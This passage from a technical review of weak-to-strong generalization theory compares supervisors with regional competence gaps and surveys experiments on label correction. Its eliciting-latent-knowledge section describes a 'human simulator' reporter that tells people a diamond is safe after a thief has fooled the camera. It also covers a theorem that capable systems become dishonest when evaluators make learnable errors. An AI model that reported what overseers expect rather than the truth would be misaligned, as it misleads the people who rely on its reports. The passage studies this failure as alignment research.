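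The guarantee weakens quickly as the supervisor's error rate approaches one half. In the correction theorem, each percentage point of non-robust inputs adds 0.67 points to the bound on the student's error when the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, 4 points when the supervisor is wrong 40% of the time, and 9 points at 45%. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing in subjects where the supervisor is close to guessing, unless the student is extremely consistent.

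### Leaving the difficult answers unmarked

If the marker leaves the whole block unmarked instead of rejecting it, the student has no wrong marks to copy. Accepting the block then adds nothing to the loss, but rejecting it still makes the student non-robust on 40 answers. The true marks now give a lower loss for any positive λ, whereas before λ had to exceed 5.

Lang and colleagues' coverage theorem can't confirm this, because 180 of the 200 unmarked answers have no marked neighbours.

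The change is even larger in the misfit theory. The student with three pairs of waves has only seven weights to learn, and the 800 correct scores determine all seven. It therefore recovers the true scores inside the block as well, and its error falls from 88% of the marker's to zero.

That result depends heavily on the 800 scores being exact. If they contain small errors that the student can represent, those errors can grow as the student extrapolates across the gap. In the worst case, the student's total squared error is about 12 times the total squared error in the scores. With ten pairs of waves, the factor exceeds 10,000, so a student this flexible could fit the scores almost perfectly and still be far off in the gap.

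Abstaining is better than marking if the marker is right only 30% of the time in the block. If the marker is right 70% of the time, the marks contain useful information, and a student that pools them can do very well. But a person with a firm misconception has no reason to abstain, so a developer can't rely on people to abstain where their marks would do harm.

If the supervisor abstains in an isolated gap in its competence, the student no longer sees misleading labels there, but the gap is still not connected to any correct ones. Neither theory predicts how the student will answer in that gap. Its answers depend on what it learned in pretraining and on how it generalizes from other subjects.

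### A student that learns to predict the marker

Some people's mistakes follow a simple rule. For example, a marker who believes that statistical significance and importance are the same thing might reject every answer that says a result can be statistically significant but unimportant. A language model can easily represent this rule, so it can learn all of these mistakes from the marker.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more general version of this problem. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. To do this well, it may have to represent facts that the camera doesn't reveal. For example, it may predict that the camera will show a diamond because a thief will tamper with the camera. The developers use answers from people who watch the video to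 train a second part, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

The reporter could learn to translate what the system represents about the vault into human terms, which Christiano and colleagues call the *direct translator*. Or it could learn to predict what a person would conclude from the video, which they call the *human simulator*. The two give the same answers when people answer correctly. When a theft is too sophisticated for people to notice, the direct translator reports it, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

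If people make systematic mistakes in the training data, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator does. Christiano and colleagues write that any systematic error could have this effect. A fixed advantage in simplicity matters less as the number of mistakes grows, so training can favor the human simulator even if the direct translator is simpler. They say that if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the direct translator, training can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The marker on the ring is wrong 1 time in 5, which is 2,000 times that rate.

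A human simulator also undermines the argument that mistakes are hard to copy. A student that memorizes individual marks has to learn where each gap begins and ends, but one with a good model of what people believe can infer those boundaries from a few examples of the misconception. It may then predict the person's mistakes on questions the person has never seen.

Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about errors in the data, and suggest several remedies:

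- Penalize an answer only if people are confident that it is clearly worse than an alternative.
- Train an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong, so that the person can withhold it.
- Find training methods that need fewer examples, which would allow a higher error rate.
- Look for examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter, then check them again or discard them.

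The first two remedies turn mistakes into abstentions, which should help in a gap that borders familiar subjects. But the first fails if the person is confident in the misconception, and the second requires the critic to persuade that person. The last remedy suits rare slips better than regional errors, because the 200 wrong marks in a block reinforce each other and removing any one of them would hardly change what the student learns.

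In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the worry. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the AI system's own model of the world. They call a system *robustly capable* if it does as well as possible on its training objective however the distribution of inputs changes. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such system is dishonest, because the system gives the answers that the evaluator would judge correct.

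Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict the experiments in which students beat their supervisors. The theorem describes students that predict their supervisors' labels as well as possible, and the students in those experiments fell short of that because of limited representations, limited data or early stopping. The misfit theorem similarly guarantees no improvement when the misfit is zero. In practice, the theorem's relevance depends on how close a given student comes to the best possible prediction of a particular kind of mistake. A misconception that follows a simple rule is probably among the first things a capable student can learn.

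Their second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer may correctly label ordinary code but miss subtle bugs in code written to deceive them. If the training method doesn't favor one robustly capable system over another, it may produce one that simulates the engineer. The theorem shows that this is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

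A preference for consistency could in principle favour the honest system. On the ring with an unmarked block, a student that predicts the marker's wrong opinions incurs a penalty of 40λ points, while one that gives the true marks incurs none. But if the block is isolated, neither student is penalised.

Other preferences may be easy to satisfy without honesty. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss proposals to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation consistent with what a person sees, then answering as if that situation were real.

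According to *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), briefly training a model on biased weak labels does not in general lead it to the true function, no matter how many labels it gets. In the paper's setting, the model's original training data and the weak labels are both biased, and a mixture of the two usually remains biased.

### When groups appear in different proportions

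A person can also be unreliable in a subject because they have seen few examples of it. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses such a supervisor. Its running example is telling cows from camels in photographs. Most cows appear in pastures and most camels in deserts, so the animals on unusual backgrounds form a minority group.

In their model, *core* features determine the true label in the same way for both groups, while *group* features only indicate which group an input belongs to. The supervisor's representation mixes the two kinds of feature heavily, and the student's separates them better. Both models can represent the true labeling function, but the supervisor makes mistakes because it learned from a limited number of noisy ground-truth labels.

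Let ηₛ be the minority's share of the data from which the supervisor learned, ηᵤ its share of the inputs that the supervisor labels for the student, and ηₜ its share of the test data. Let D measure how far apart the two groups are in the supervisor's representation, compared with the spread within each group. Finally, let p be one plus the number of group dimensions in the supervisor's representation, so p is at least 2. If the student has plenty of weak labels and its group features have nothing in common with the supervisor's, the theorems reduce to

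supervisor's error = K(p + (ηₜ − ηₛ)²D)

student's error = K(1 + (ηᵤ − ηₛ)²D)

K is the same in both lines. It grows with the noise in the true labels and with the number of core features per true label.

If ηᵤ equals ηₛ, the student's error is K, so the student always beats its supervisor. More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that when the two shares match, weak-to-strong generalization occurs with enough weak labels. When the shares differ, the student's error grows with the square of the difference, and even unlimited weak labels don't remove this extra error.

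For example, suppose p = 2, D = 20, ηₛ = 40% and the test data are balanced. The supervisor's error is then 2.2K.

| Minority share of the student's inputs | Student's error | Improvement over the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2K | 1.0K |
| 40% | 1.0K | 1.2K |
| 30% | 1.2K | 1.0K |
| 20% | 1.8K | 0.4K |
| 10% | 2.8K | −0.6K |

Balanced inputs are not the best choice for the student, even when the test data are balanced. The student averages the supervisor's errors over its own mix of inputs, and this average is smallest when that mix matches the one the supervisor learned from. Similarly, when a line is fitted to data, the estimate is most certain near the average of the data and less certain towards the extremes.

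These formulas change if the two models represent groups in similar ways. The student then learns more of the supervisor's errors, which shrinks its advantage, and the best minority share can move away from ηₛ.

The theory also implies that a fair student is not always the most accurate one. If the two representations have nothing in common and the student's inputs are balanced, its expected error is the same in both groups, even if the supervisor learned from unbalanced data. But a different mix of inputs can sometimes lower that error.

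### Tests on images with misleading backgrounds

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on four image datasets, using five pretrained vision models to form ten supervisor-student pairs. They kept each model's representation fixed and trained only a final classifier. In *Waterbirds*, bird type correlates with background; in *BFFHQ*, age correlates with gender; and in *ImageNet-9*, objects correlate with backgrounds. They built the fourth, *BG-COCO*, by placing cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. In the original training data, the minority share was 5% in Waterbirds and BG-COCO, 0.5% in BFFHQ and zero in ImageNet-9.

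The first experiments used supervisors trained on balanced data and varied the minority share of the inputs that the supervisors labelled for the students. Raising this share from zero towards one half increased the gain in average accuracy in 36 of the 40 combinations of dataset and model pair. When the supervisors were trained on the original, unbalanced data, making the students' inputs more balanced reduced the gain in 32 of the 40 combinations. The theory is about regression, so it is encouraging that its main prediction also holds for most of these classifiers.

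The proposed remedy, *Enhanced-W2S*, starts with ordinary training on the weak labels. It then keeps the inputs on which the student is most confident and retrains the student on their weak labels with a different loss,

(1 − pᵠ)/q

where p is now the probability that the student gives to the weak label, and q is a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary cross-entropy grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a few confidently contradicted labels can dominate training. Here the loss can't exceed 1/q, which is about 1.4 when q is 0.7.

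The method improved average accuracy over ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons. Half of the 70 used unbalanced supervisors and balanced student inputs, and the other half used balanced supervisors and unbalanced student inputs.

| Dataset | Relative gain in average accuracy | Relative gain in accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ | 4.3% | 3.8% |
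| BG-COCO | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.7% | no clearly defined worst group |

When an unbalanced supervisor labelled balanced inputs, the student's most confident predictions were almost all on majority images, and the supervisor's labels for those images were nearly always correct. Selecting them therefore excluded many of the images that the supervisor judged poorly. On Waterbirds, skipping this selection lowered average accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 1 point.

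Enhanced-W2S doesn't need group labels, but its settings have to be chosen. The researchers searched over the share of inputs to keep and the value of q, and took validation data from the balanced test set when they needed it. A developer whose supervisor has an unknown gap may not have balanced data for this.

### Inexperience and misconception

The closest human counterpart to this supervisor is a radiologist who has seen few images from one kind of scanner. The theory predicts that asking the radiologist to label many more of those images could reduce the student's advantage, even if the student will later have to judge many such images.

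The comparison works less well for a person with a misconception. In Liu and colleagues' model, a supervisor with unlimited true labels learns the truth in both groups. Its mistakes come from noise and, on average, don't lean in any direction. Someone who misunderstands statistics can mark thousands of answers without improving, and their errors keep favouring the same wrong conclusions.

The model also assumes that the same features determine the true label in both groups, so that the supervisor's knowledge of the majority is useful for the minority. This is plausible for cows on different backgrounds, but less plausible for history and organic chemistry, which require different knowledge. A developer can also count the minority examples in a model's training data, but has no comparable record of what a person has learned from.

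A remedy that relies on the student's confidence could fail in the cases that matter most. On the ring with one large block of wrong marks, the student is confidently wrong in the middle of the block, where its output is close to 1, and uncertain at the edges, where its output is close to 0.5. Keeping only the confident predictions would remove the answers at the edges and leave most of the mistakes in the training data.

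Combining several supervisors is another option if they have different gaps. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* introduces RAVEN, which learns how much weight to give each weak model while it trains the student. On inputs unlike those the weak models learned from, RAVEN beat the alternatives by more than 30%, and it gave more weight to the more accurate models. But reweighting can't correct an error that all the supervisors share.

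## Measurements of the theories' conditions on real data

The predictions for regional errors depend on quantities that the theorems take as given, such as the expansion rate c and the misfit. Researchers have measured these quantities in a few cases, but always with a model or a simple rule as the supervisor. The results support parts of both theories, but most of the measurements are averages over a whole class or dataset, so we can learn little from them about supervisors who fail in one subject.

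### Estimating expansion from a sample

Let A contain the wrongly labelled inputs of one class and B the correctly labelled ones. For any set U within B, the expansion rate is

c(U) = P(N(U) | A) / P(U | B)

The rate for the whole dataset is the smallest c(U) over all sets U that a student in the class could generate and that make up more than a fraction q of B.

The denominator is easy to estimate from a sample of B. The numerator is harder, because a finite sample may contain no pairs of neighbours. For example, two film reviews in a dataset are rarely paraphrases of each other, even though each has many possible paraphrases.

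Lang and colleagues avoid this problem with a *neighbourhood oracle*, a procedure that takes an input from A and produces one of its neighbours in B. If that neighbour is in U, the original input belongs to N(U). Counting these cases can underestimate the numerator but not overestimate it, since an input may have other neighbours in U that the oracle didn't produce.

If we leave robustness aside, U is the set of correctly labelled inputs on which the student is right, so the estimate of c is the student's accuracy on the oracle's outputs divided by its accuracy on ordinary correctly labelled inputs. With accuracies of 72% and 90%, c would be 0.8.

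Their Theorem 5.1 shows that, with high probability and for all relevant sets at once, the measured rate exceeds the true rate by at most an amount that shrinks roughly like √(V/n). Here n is the number of inputs sampled from A, and V is the *VC dimension* of the collection of sets, meaning the largest number of inputs that these sets can split in every possible way. With two labels, the sets of mistakes that students can make have a VC dimension no higher than that of the student class, so a simpler student class needs a smaller sample.

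The constants in the theorem are very large. A linear classifier with 768 features has a VC dimension of 769. Suppose we draw samples of equal size from A and B, every relevant set makes up at least half of B, and we want the error in c to be at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. The formal version of the theorem requires about 1.9 billion inputs from each. The theorem proves that finite data can be enough, but it isn't a practical guide to sample size.

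Measuring c also requires finding the worst set. Checking every subset is coNP-complete, so no efficient method is known, and Lang and colleagues leave open whether one exists for just the sets that students can generate. They instead retrain the student on several random parts of the training data, calculate c for each student and report the smallest value. A student they didn't train could have a lower c, so this heuristic tends to overestimate the minimum, while the oracle tends to underestimate it. The reported value could therefore be above or below the true c.

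### Film reviews and a two-word rule

Lang and colleagues tested their theory on IMDb film reviews, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The supervisor was the earlier rule based on the words "incredible" and "horrible", which abstains on 94% of these reviews. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents a text as a list of numbers. They trained it five times, each on a random 80% of the covered reviews.

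The oracle rewrites reviews. For example, the rule labels one negative review positive because it calls watching the film "an incredible burden". A paraphrasing model first removes the misleading word "incredible", and GPT-4 then changes the phrase to "a horrible burden". The review means the same as before, but the rule now labels it correctly.

| Covered reviews | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
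| Supervisor's error | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's disagreement with the supervisor | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |

The disagreement and the student's error are the worst values from five training runs. For negative reviews, the bound is below the supervisor's error, and the student did much better than the supervisor. For positive reviews, the bound guarantees no improvement, and the worst student was slightly less accurate than the supervisor. Lang and colleagues conclude that their theory can distinguish cases where pseudolabel correction occurs from cases where it doesn't.

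This is encouraging, but it rests on two cases, and the failure is less clear than it looks. Over five runs, the student averaged 69.1% accuracy on covered positive reviews and the rule averaged 67.1%. The standard deviation between runs was 4.6 points, so the student may have improved slightly or not at all. For negative reviews, the paper's table of averages gives a mean error of 4.5% and a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so at least one run must have had an error of 5% or more. That is about equal to the bound and higher than the 4% reported as the worst case.

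The calculated bounds also leave out the penalty for non-robustness. This may not matter much for negative reviews, because if the student were non-robust on 10% of them, the tighter version of the bound would rise from 5% to about 7%. For positive reviews, Theorem 4.1 applies only if the student disagrees with the label or is non-robust on at most about 29% of inputs, and disagreement alone reaches that limit.

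To check that rewriting hadn't changed a review's true label, the researchers kept only rewritten reviews that passed a classifier trained on true labels. This classifier apparently used the same SentenceBERT representation as the student, so the surviving reviews may be unusually easy for the student, which would make the measured c too high.

### An uneven supervisor, but a mild kind of unevenness

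The overall accuracy figures do not show how much the results differed between positive and negative reviews. The two-word rule was right on about 82% of the reviews it labelled, but its error rate was three times as high for positive reviews as for negative ones. The student's average accuracy on covered reviews was about 87%, and most of the improvement came from the negative reviews, where the rule was already good.

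A person's gap in competence is usually a harder case than this rule. The rule's error rate was below one half in both classes, and its mistakes depended on a single word that can appear in almost any kind of review. Wrongly and correctly labelled reviews were therefore close together, and the oracle could move from one to the other by changing that word.

The exam marker's mistakes in statistics come from misunderstanding the content of an answer. Rewording such an answer would rarely get the marker to judge it correctly, so an oracle based on paraphrases would usually fail to find a correctly marked neighbour. The IMDb result shows that expansion can be high when wording misleads a supervisor, but not that it is high when a supervisor doesn't understand the subject.

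### Reviews that the rule left unlabelled

For uncovered reviews, Lang and colleagues measured expansion to correctly labelled and wrongly labelled reviews separately.

| Uncovered reviews | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion to correctly labelled reviews | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion to wrongly labelled reviews | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound on the student's error | 37% | 33% |
| Student's error, worst of five runs | 16% | 29% |

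The student did much better than guessing on both classes. Its supervisor labelled only 6% of the reviews, but the student averaged 81.8% accuracy across the whole test set, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels. A classifier that only counted words reached 50.1%, because it called every uncovered review negative.

However, the bound for negative reviews is sensitive to small changes in the measurements, because expansion to correctly labelled reviews is so low that the formula divides one small difference by another. If the student had disagreed with the supervisor on 13% of covered negative reviews instead of 12%, the bound would have risen by almost 30 percentage points.

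These reviews are also a favourable test of coverage expansion. The rule skipped them because they contained neither of two particular words, and a paraphrase can add either word.

### Cell nuclei in a rat's brain

Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, applied the correction theorem to the task of outlining individual cell nuclei in microscope images. The supervisor was the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose image model, combined with rules that removed some of its obvious mistakes. Training the student required no human labels, but measuring the theorem's quantities did, so the researchers annotated 100 of the training images.

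They treated each outline as either right or wrong and described each nucleus by seven features, such as its size, its contrast and how much of it other nuclei covered. They counted nuclei with similar features as neighbours. The supervisor was wrong on 19% of nuclei, the student disagreed with it on 17% and was non-robust on 15%, and c was 0.43. The resulting bound on the student's error was 32%. The actual error was 16% in the paper's table and 17% in its text.

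Bai and colleagues consider the bound reasonably close to the observed error. But it is far above the supervisor's 19% error, so it would have held even if the student had been much worse than its supervisor. The tighter version of the bound is about 25%, which still doesn't guarantee any improvement. It is also unclear whether the theorem applies, because with these values it requires that the student disagree with the label or be non-robust on at most 26% of nuclei. The two shares add to 32%, so they would have to overlap on about 6% of nuclei, and the published figures don't show whether they do.

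The study is still interesting because its supervisor handled overlapping nuclei badly, which is something like a regional gap. The student appeared to do better on clusters of dim and overlapping nuclei. But the researchers had added artificial overlaps to its training data by pasting isolated nuclei on top of each other, which gave it labels for the kind of case where the supervisor failed. The student also saw eight image channels, while the supervisor saw only two. So we can't tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from correct labels spreading to neighbouring nuclei.

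### Does the gain equal the misfit?

The misfit theory makes the more precise prediction that the student's squared error should fall by at least the misfit. Charikar and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, using a random five-layer network as the true representation and 100 linear functions of it as new tasks. For each task, a weaker model learned from 2,000 true labels and then labelled 2,000 fresh inputs for the student.

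The gain matched the misfit almost exactly, both when the student had the true representation and when it had only an approximation. The second case is a better test, because the two quantities are mathematically equal for a linear student that can represent the truth, so in the first case only sampling and training error could make them differ. The match also held when a nonlinear function was added after the student's final layer, which made the student's class non-convex, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

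They then turned to three datasets of molecular properties. The student used a 12-layer pretrained model, and its supervisors used two-layer models of eight widths with very little pretraining. The table shows the results for Lipop, a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat.

| Supervisor's width | Supervisor's error minus misfit | Student's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 | 0.174 |
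| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 | 0.156 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 | 0.087 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 | 0.082 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 | 0.068 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 | 0.044 |

If the basic theorem's assumptions held exactly, the student's error would never exceed the number in the second column. It exceeds that number in all eight rows, and the same happens in all 16 rows for the other two datasets, ESOL and FreeSolv. Five of those 16 limits are negative, though an average squared error can't be. Charikar and colleagues attribute these results to the extra terms for finite data and for true functions that the student can't represent.

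An identity from Li and Cai helps to explain the difference. For a linear student that fits its labels as well as possible,

gain = misfit − 2 × the average of (truth × leftover)

where the leftover is the part of the weak labels that the student couldn't fit. If the leftover is pure error, its average product with the truth is zero and the gain equals the misfit. If it contains some of the truth, the student has thrown away useful information. In the earlier example where the student smoothed away a real pattern in the scores, this average was 16, so a misfit of 16 became a gain of −16. On Lipop, the difference was largest with two of the wider supervisors, perhaps because their labels contained more real patterns that the student couldn't fit. Finite data could also account for part of it.

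Charikar and colleagues suggest using the second column to choose between students. The student with the lowest value was the best one on Lipop and ESOL, but on FreeSolv it had an error of 5.00, compared with 3.84 for the best student. The method also has limited practical use, because calculating the supervisor's error requires true labels, which a developer could use to test the students directly.

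The gain also broadly followed the misfit in two language tasks, scoring essays by school students learning English and rating French reviews of public services. The supervisors were again smaller models rather than people, even though the essay task resembles exam marking.

### Language and image classification

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the classification version with 100 combined heads and the reversed training objective. GPT-2 supervised three larger models from the same family on four language datasets, and AlexNet, an older image model, supervised two stronger image models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

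On all four language datasets, every student had a lower loss than its supervisor. Larger students had larger misfit and lower loss, and on three of the datasets accuracy never fell as student size increased. Loss and accuracy also improved with misfit on the image datasets, so misfit was a good guide to how these students ranked.

The misfit consistently overestimated the students' gain, although under the theorem it should exceed the gain by no more than an error term. Using more heads narrowed the difference on every dataset except ImageNet, but didn't remove it. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's main explanation is that the students couldn't represent the truth, since they had a substantial test loss even when trained on true labels.

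To check this, they replaced the true labels in the evaluation with the predictions of the best strong model trained on true labels. Gain and misfit then matched much more closely, which supports their explanation. But the student can represent the new target by construction, so the test shows that weak supervision brought the student closer to what it could have learned from true labels, not how much closer it came to the true labels themselves.

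Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a version that requires neither a convex class nor a student that can represent the truth. They average over the randomness in training both models and obtain

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε

For squared error, ε is proportional to the student's root-mean-square error multiplied by the student's distance from the average of all the supervisors that could have led to it, weighted by their probability. If the student matches that average, ε is zero and the student is guaranteed to improve on its supervisor by the misfit.

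This makes the missing term explicit, but the term contains the student's own error, so calculating it still requires true labels. The guaranteed improvement comes only from mistakes that differ between supervisors. If all the possible supervisors make the same mistake in statistics, their average makes it too, and a student that matches the average will repeat it.

All these tests cover few combinations of models and tasks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) covers more, testing whether similarity between supervisor and student predicts the gain across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the gain depends on how well the two models complement each other as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

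### How a good measurement can hide a failing region

Suppose a supervisor grades 10,000 correct answers and wrongly rejects 1,100 of them. Of these mistakes, 1,000 are scattered across familiar subjects and 100 make up an isolated gap in a rare subject. The student corrects all the scattered mistakes, copies the 100 in the gap and agrees with the supervisor everywhere else.

If every scattered mistake has correctly marked neighbours, the measured c is 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91. The supervisor's error rate is 11% and the student disagrees with 10% of the marks. The tighter bound then limits the student's error to 1%, which matches its actual error rate, but the student is still wrong on every answer in the rare subject.

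Measuring c separately in the rare subject, where it is zero, would reveal the problem. The theorems allow this finer division, but someone has to suspect the subject in advance and find true labels for it. Retraining the student on random subsets of the data wouldn't reveal the problem, because each new student would probably copy the gap and produce the same c.

The misfit has the same weakness. In the earlier example of the ring with one large block of mistakes, the student improved on average but not in the middle of the block. A test of either theory for uneven supervisors therefore has to report the student's errors inside the gap separately from those outside it.

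## Experiments that change where the supervisor is wrong

Researchers can test whether the location of a supervisor's errors matters by moving the errors while keeping its accuracy fixed. Burns and colleagues did this in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family. Those models are now old, but the experiments separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the error pattern, which averages over natural datasets can't do.

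### Equal accuracy, different errors

Their simplest experiment used SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features in one model's numerical representation of each question. The student could use those features and others, so it could represent every mistake the supervisor made. The supervisor learned from 10,000 true labels and then labelled another 13,000 questions for the student.

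The student barely improved on this supervisor. But when Burns and colleagues replaced the weak labels with true labels, randomly flipped to give the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also added random errors to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's own, so it was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before they added the noise.

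This is what the misfit theory predicts, and the expansion theory also predicts the gain with random errors.

For a second experiment, Burns and colleagues started from the true labels of several language datasets. They reversed just enough of them to match a small model's error rate, and chose which ones to reverse in five ways:

- at random;
- the longest questions;
- the shortest questions;
- the questions on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident;
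- the questions on which that strong model was most confidently correct.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) differed widely between the small model's own labels and label sets with the same accuracy but different errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With the small model's labels, they often improved for a while and then began to copy its mistakes. Students copied errors much sooner when the errors were on the longest questions.

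The errors on long questions are regional, and both theories predict that they are easier to copy than random ones. But a supervisor who reverses every label in a region is an odd model of a person. Such a supervisor would reject all the good statistics answers and accept all the bad ones, whereas a real marker might reject them all.

Two markers with the same error rate can have very different effects on a student. Suppose a linear student has one feature for whether an answer is right and another for whether it is about statistics, and half the answers in every field are right. If 20% of the answers are about statistics and the marker reverses all of those labels, the student makes no mistakes, because it can't represent a rule that flips in one field. If 40% are about statistics and the marker rejects them all, the marker's error rate is also 20%, but the student learns to reject every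 statistics answer. A fully trained neural network can learn either pattern, though the blanket rejection is simpler.

### Telling the student what the supervisor thinks

Burns and colleagues also made copying the supervisor as easy as possible by adding to every question a sentence that stated the supervisor's opinion and asked the student for its own. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002.

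Both theories predict this failure. The student can represent the weak labels perfectly, so there is no misfit. Expansion doesn't help either. Paraphrasing the question leaves the supervisor's opinion in place, so a student that copies the opinion is perfectly consistent between paraphrases. A model that can work out what a person would think could copy that opinion without the extra sentence, so this experiment resembles the human simulator described earlier.

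### Larger students and the confidence loss

The finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes is harder to explain. Burns and colleagues observed it in language tasks, chess and reward modelling, and in the language tasks the effect was strongest on questions the supervisor got wrong. As discussed earlier, this could happen either because the student's features differ from the supervisor's or because there are too few weak labels.

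There is some evidence that the amount of training matters. On language tasks, stopping at the best point gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, though finding that point required true labels. The students were therefore learning some of the supervisor's errors late in training.

To reduce this, Burns and colleagues introduced a *confidence loss*, which trains the student towards a mixture of the weak label and its own current answer:

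target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's answer

The student's answer here is 0 or 1, with a cut-off that assigns 1 to half of each batch. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α on that answer rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. At 0.75, the student's answer outweighs even a completely certain weak label, so if the weak label is 1 and the student's answer is 0, the target is 0.25.

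The confidence loss raised the median PGR across 22 language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Most of the change came from the student copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases the student matched the correct labels more often than the supervisor's labels it was trained on.

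The confidence loss strengthens whatever the student predicts early in training. It should therefore help with a regional gap if the student already gets that region right from pretraining and the weak labels don't change its answers first. If the student quickly learns a wrong rule for a region, the loss would make it more confident in that rule. When Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every question, average PGR with the confidence loss was only 0.046, although the loss still helped on several tasks.

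They also tested the expansion theory almost directly by having the student rephrase each input and penalizing it for answering the two versions differently. This produced no improvement on the language datasets they tried, though they didn't tune the method carefully. The result is disappointing for the theory but doesn't refute it, because a small model that misjudges a question may also misjudge its paraphrases, leaving no correct labels nearby to spread.

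### True labels on easy inputs only

A supervisor that labels easy inputs correctly and abstains on hard ones leaves some inputs unlabeled but gives no wrong labels. Burns and colleagues simulated this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. They trained models on the correct first moves of easy puzzles, using rating cutoffs between 800 and 1,300, and tested them on all puzzles and on hard ones rated 2,000 or more.

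Training on easy puzzles improved the models' average accuracy, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1,500 or higher. But on the hard puzzles, the models did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. This fits the idea that correct labels help nearby inputs first. It gives less reason to hope that a student with good features will extrapolate from perfect labels, as the student on the ring did when the marker left the block blank.

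Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) got much better results in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They used school and university science questions, general-knowledge questions and mathematical word problems, and measured

(easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

where each term is accuracy on hard questions, after training on easy questions, no questions or hard questions. This differs from PGR because the baseline is the untrained student and not the supervisor. With Llama-2-70b, a model with 70 billion parameters, easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the benefit of hard ones.

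The gap in difficulty between the examples and the test still mattered. When the test was university science, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the benefit and third-grade examples recovered 57%. The prompt contained only ten examples, so the model can't have learned university science from them. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, though they couldn't rule out that some test questions were in the pretraining data.

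Training on easy examples can even work better than training on hard ones when the hard labels contain more errors. Hase and colleagues mislabelled university questions twice as often as easier school questions. Once the error rates reached 20% for university questions and 10% for school questions, training on the school questions gave better results on the university questions. The experiment varied the number of wrong labels but did not test errors that share a misconception, which could make the hard labels even worse.

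Later results for large jumps in difficulty are less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels based on how models performed on them. Generalization fell significantly as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. The similarity between training and test questions therefore seems to matter more than how easy the training questions are.

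The questions a person gets wrong may differ from those they get right in kind rather than difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on short procedures, such as three-step plans, usually helped with longer ones of the same form. But it had almost no benefit, or even hurt, on procedures represented in a different form, unless the researchers used a two-stage training curriculum. Chemistry could be more like a new form than a harder version of biology. If so, accurate marks in biology would help less with chemistry than the easy-to-hard results suggest.

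### Keeping only labels that are probably right

A developer can discard doubtful labels instead of waiting for the supervisor to abstain. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very poor, at about 60% accuracy, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. The supervisors were small models whose confidence usually matched their accuracy, and we can't expect the same of a person with a misconception.

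In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) looked at what such a filter removes. They had a supervisor answer each mathematics question ten times and kept only the questions on which enough answers agreed. The table shows the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, for a Llama 3 supervisor with 8 billion parameters and a student with 70 billion. The supervisor scored 23.8%, and a student trained on true labels scored 33.2%.

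| Agreement required | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2% | 36% |
| 50% | 30.0% | 66% |
| 70% | 34.4% | 113% |
| 90% | 32.6% | 94% |
| 100% | 22.6% | −13% |

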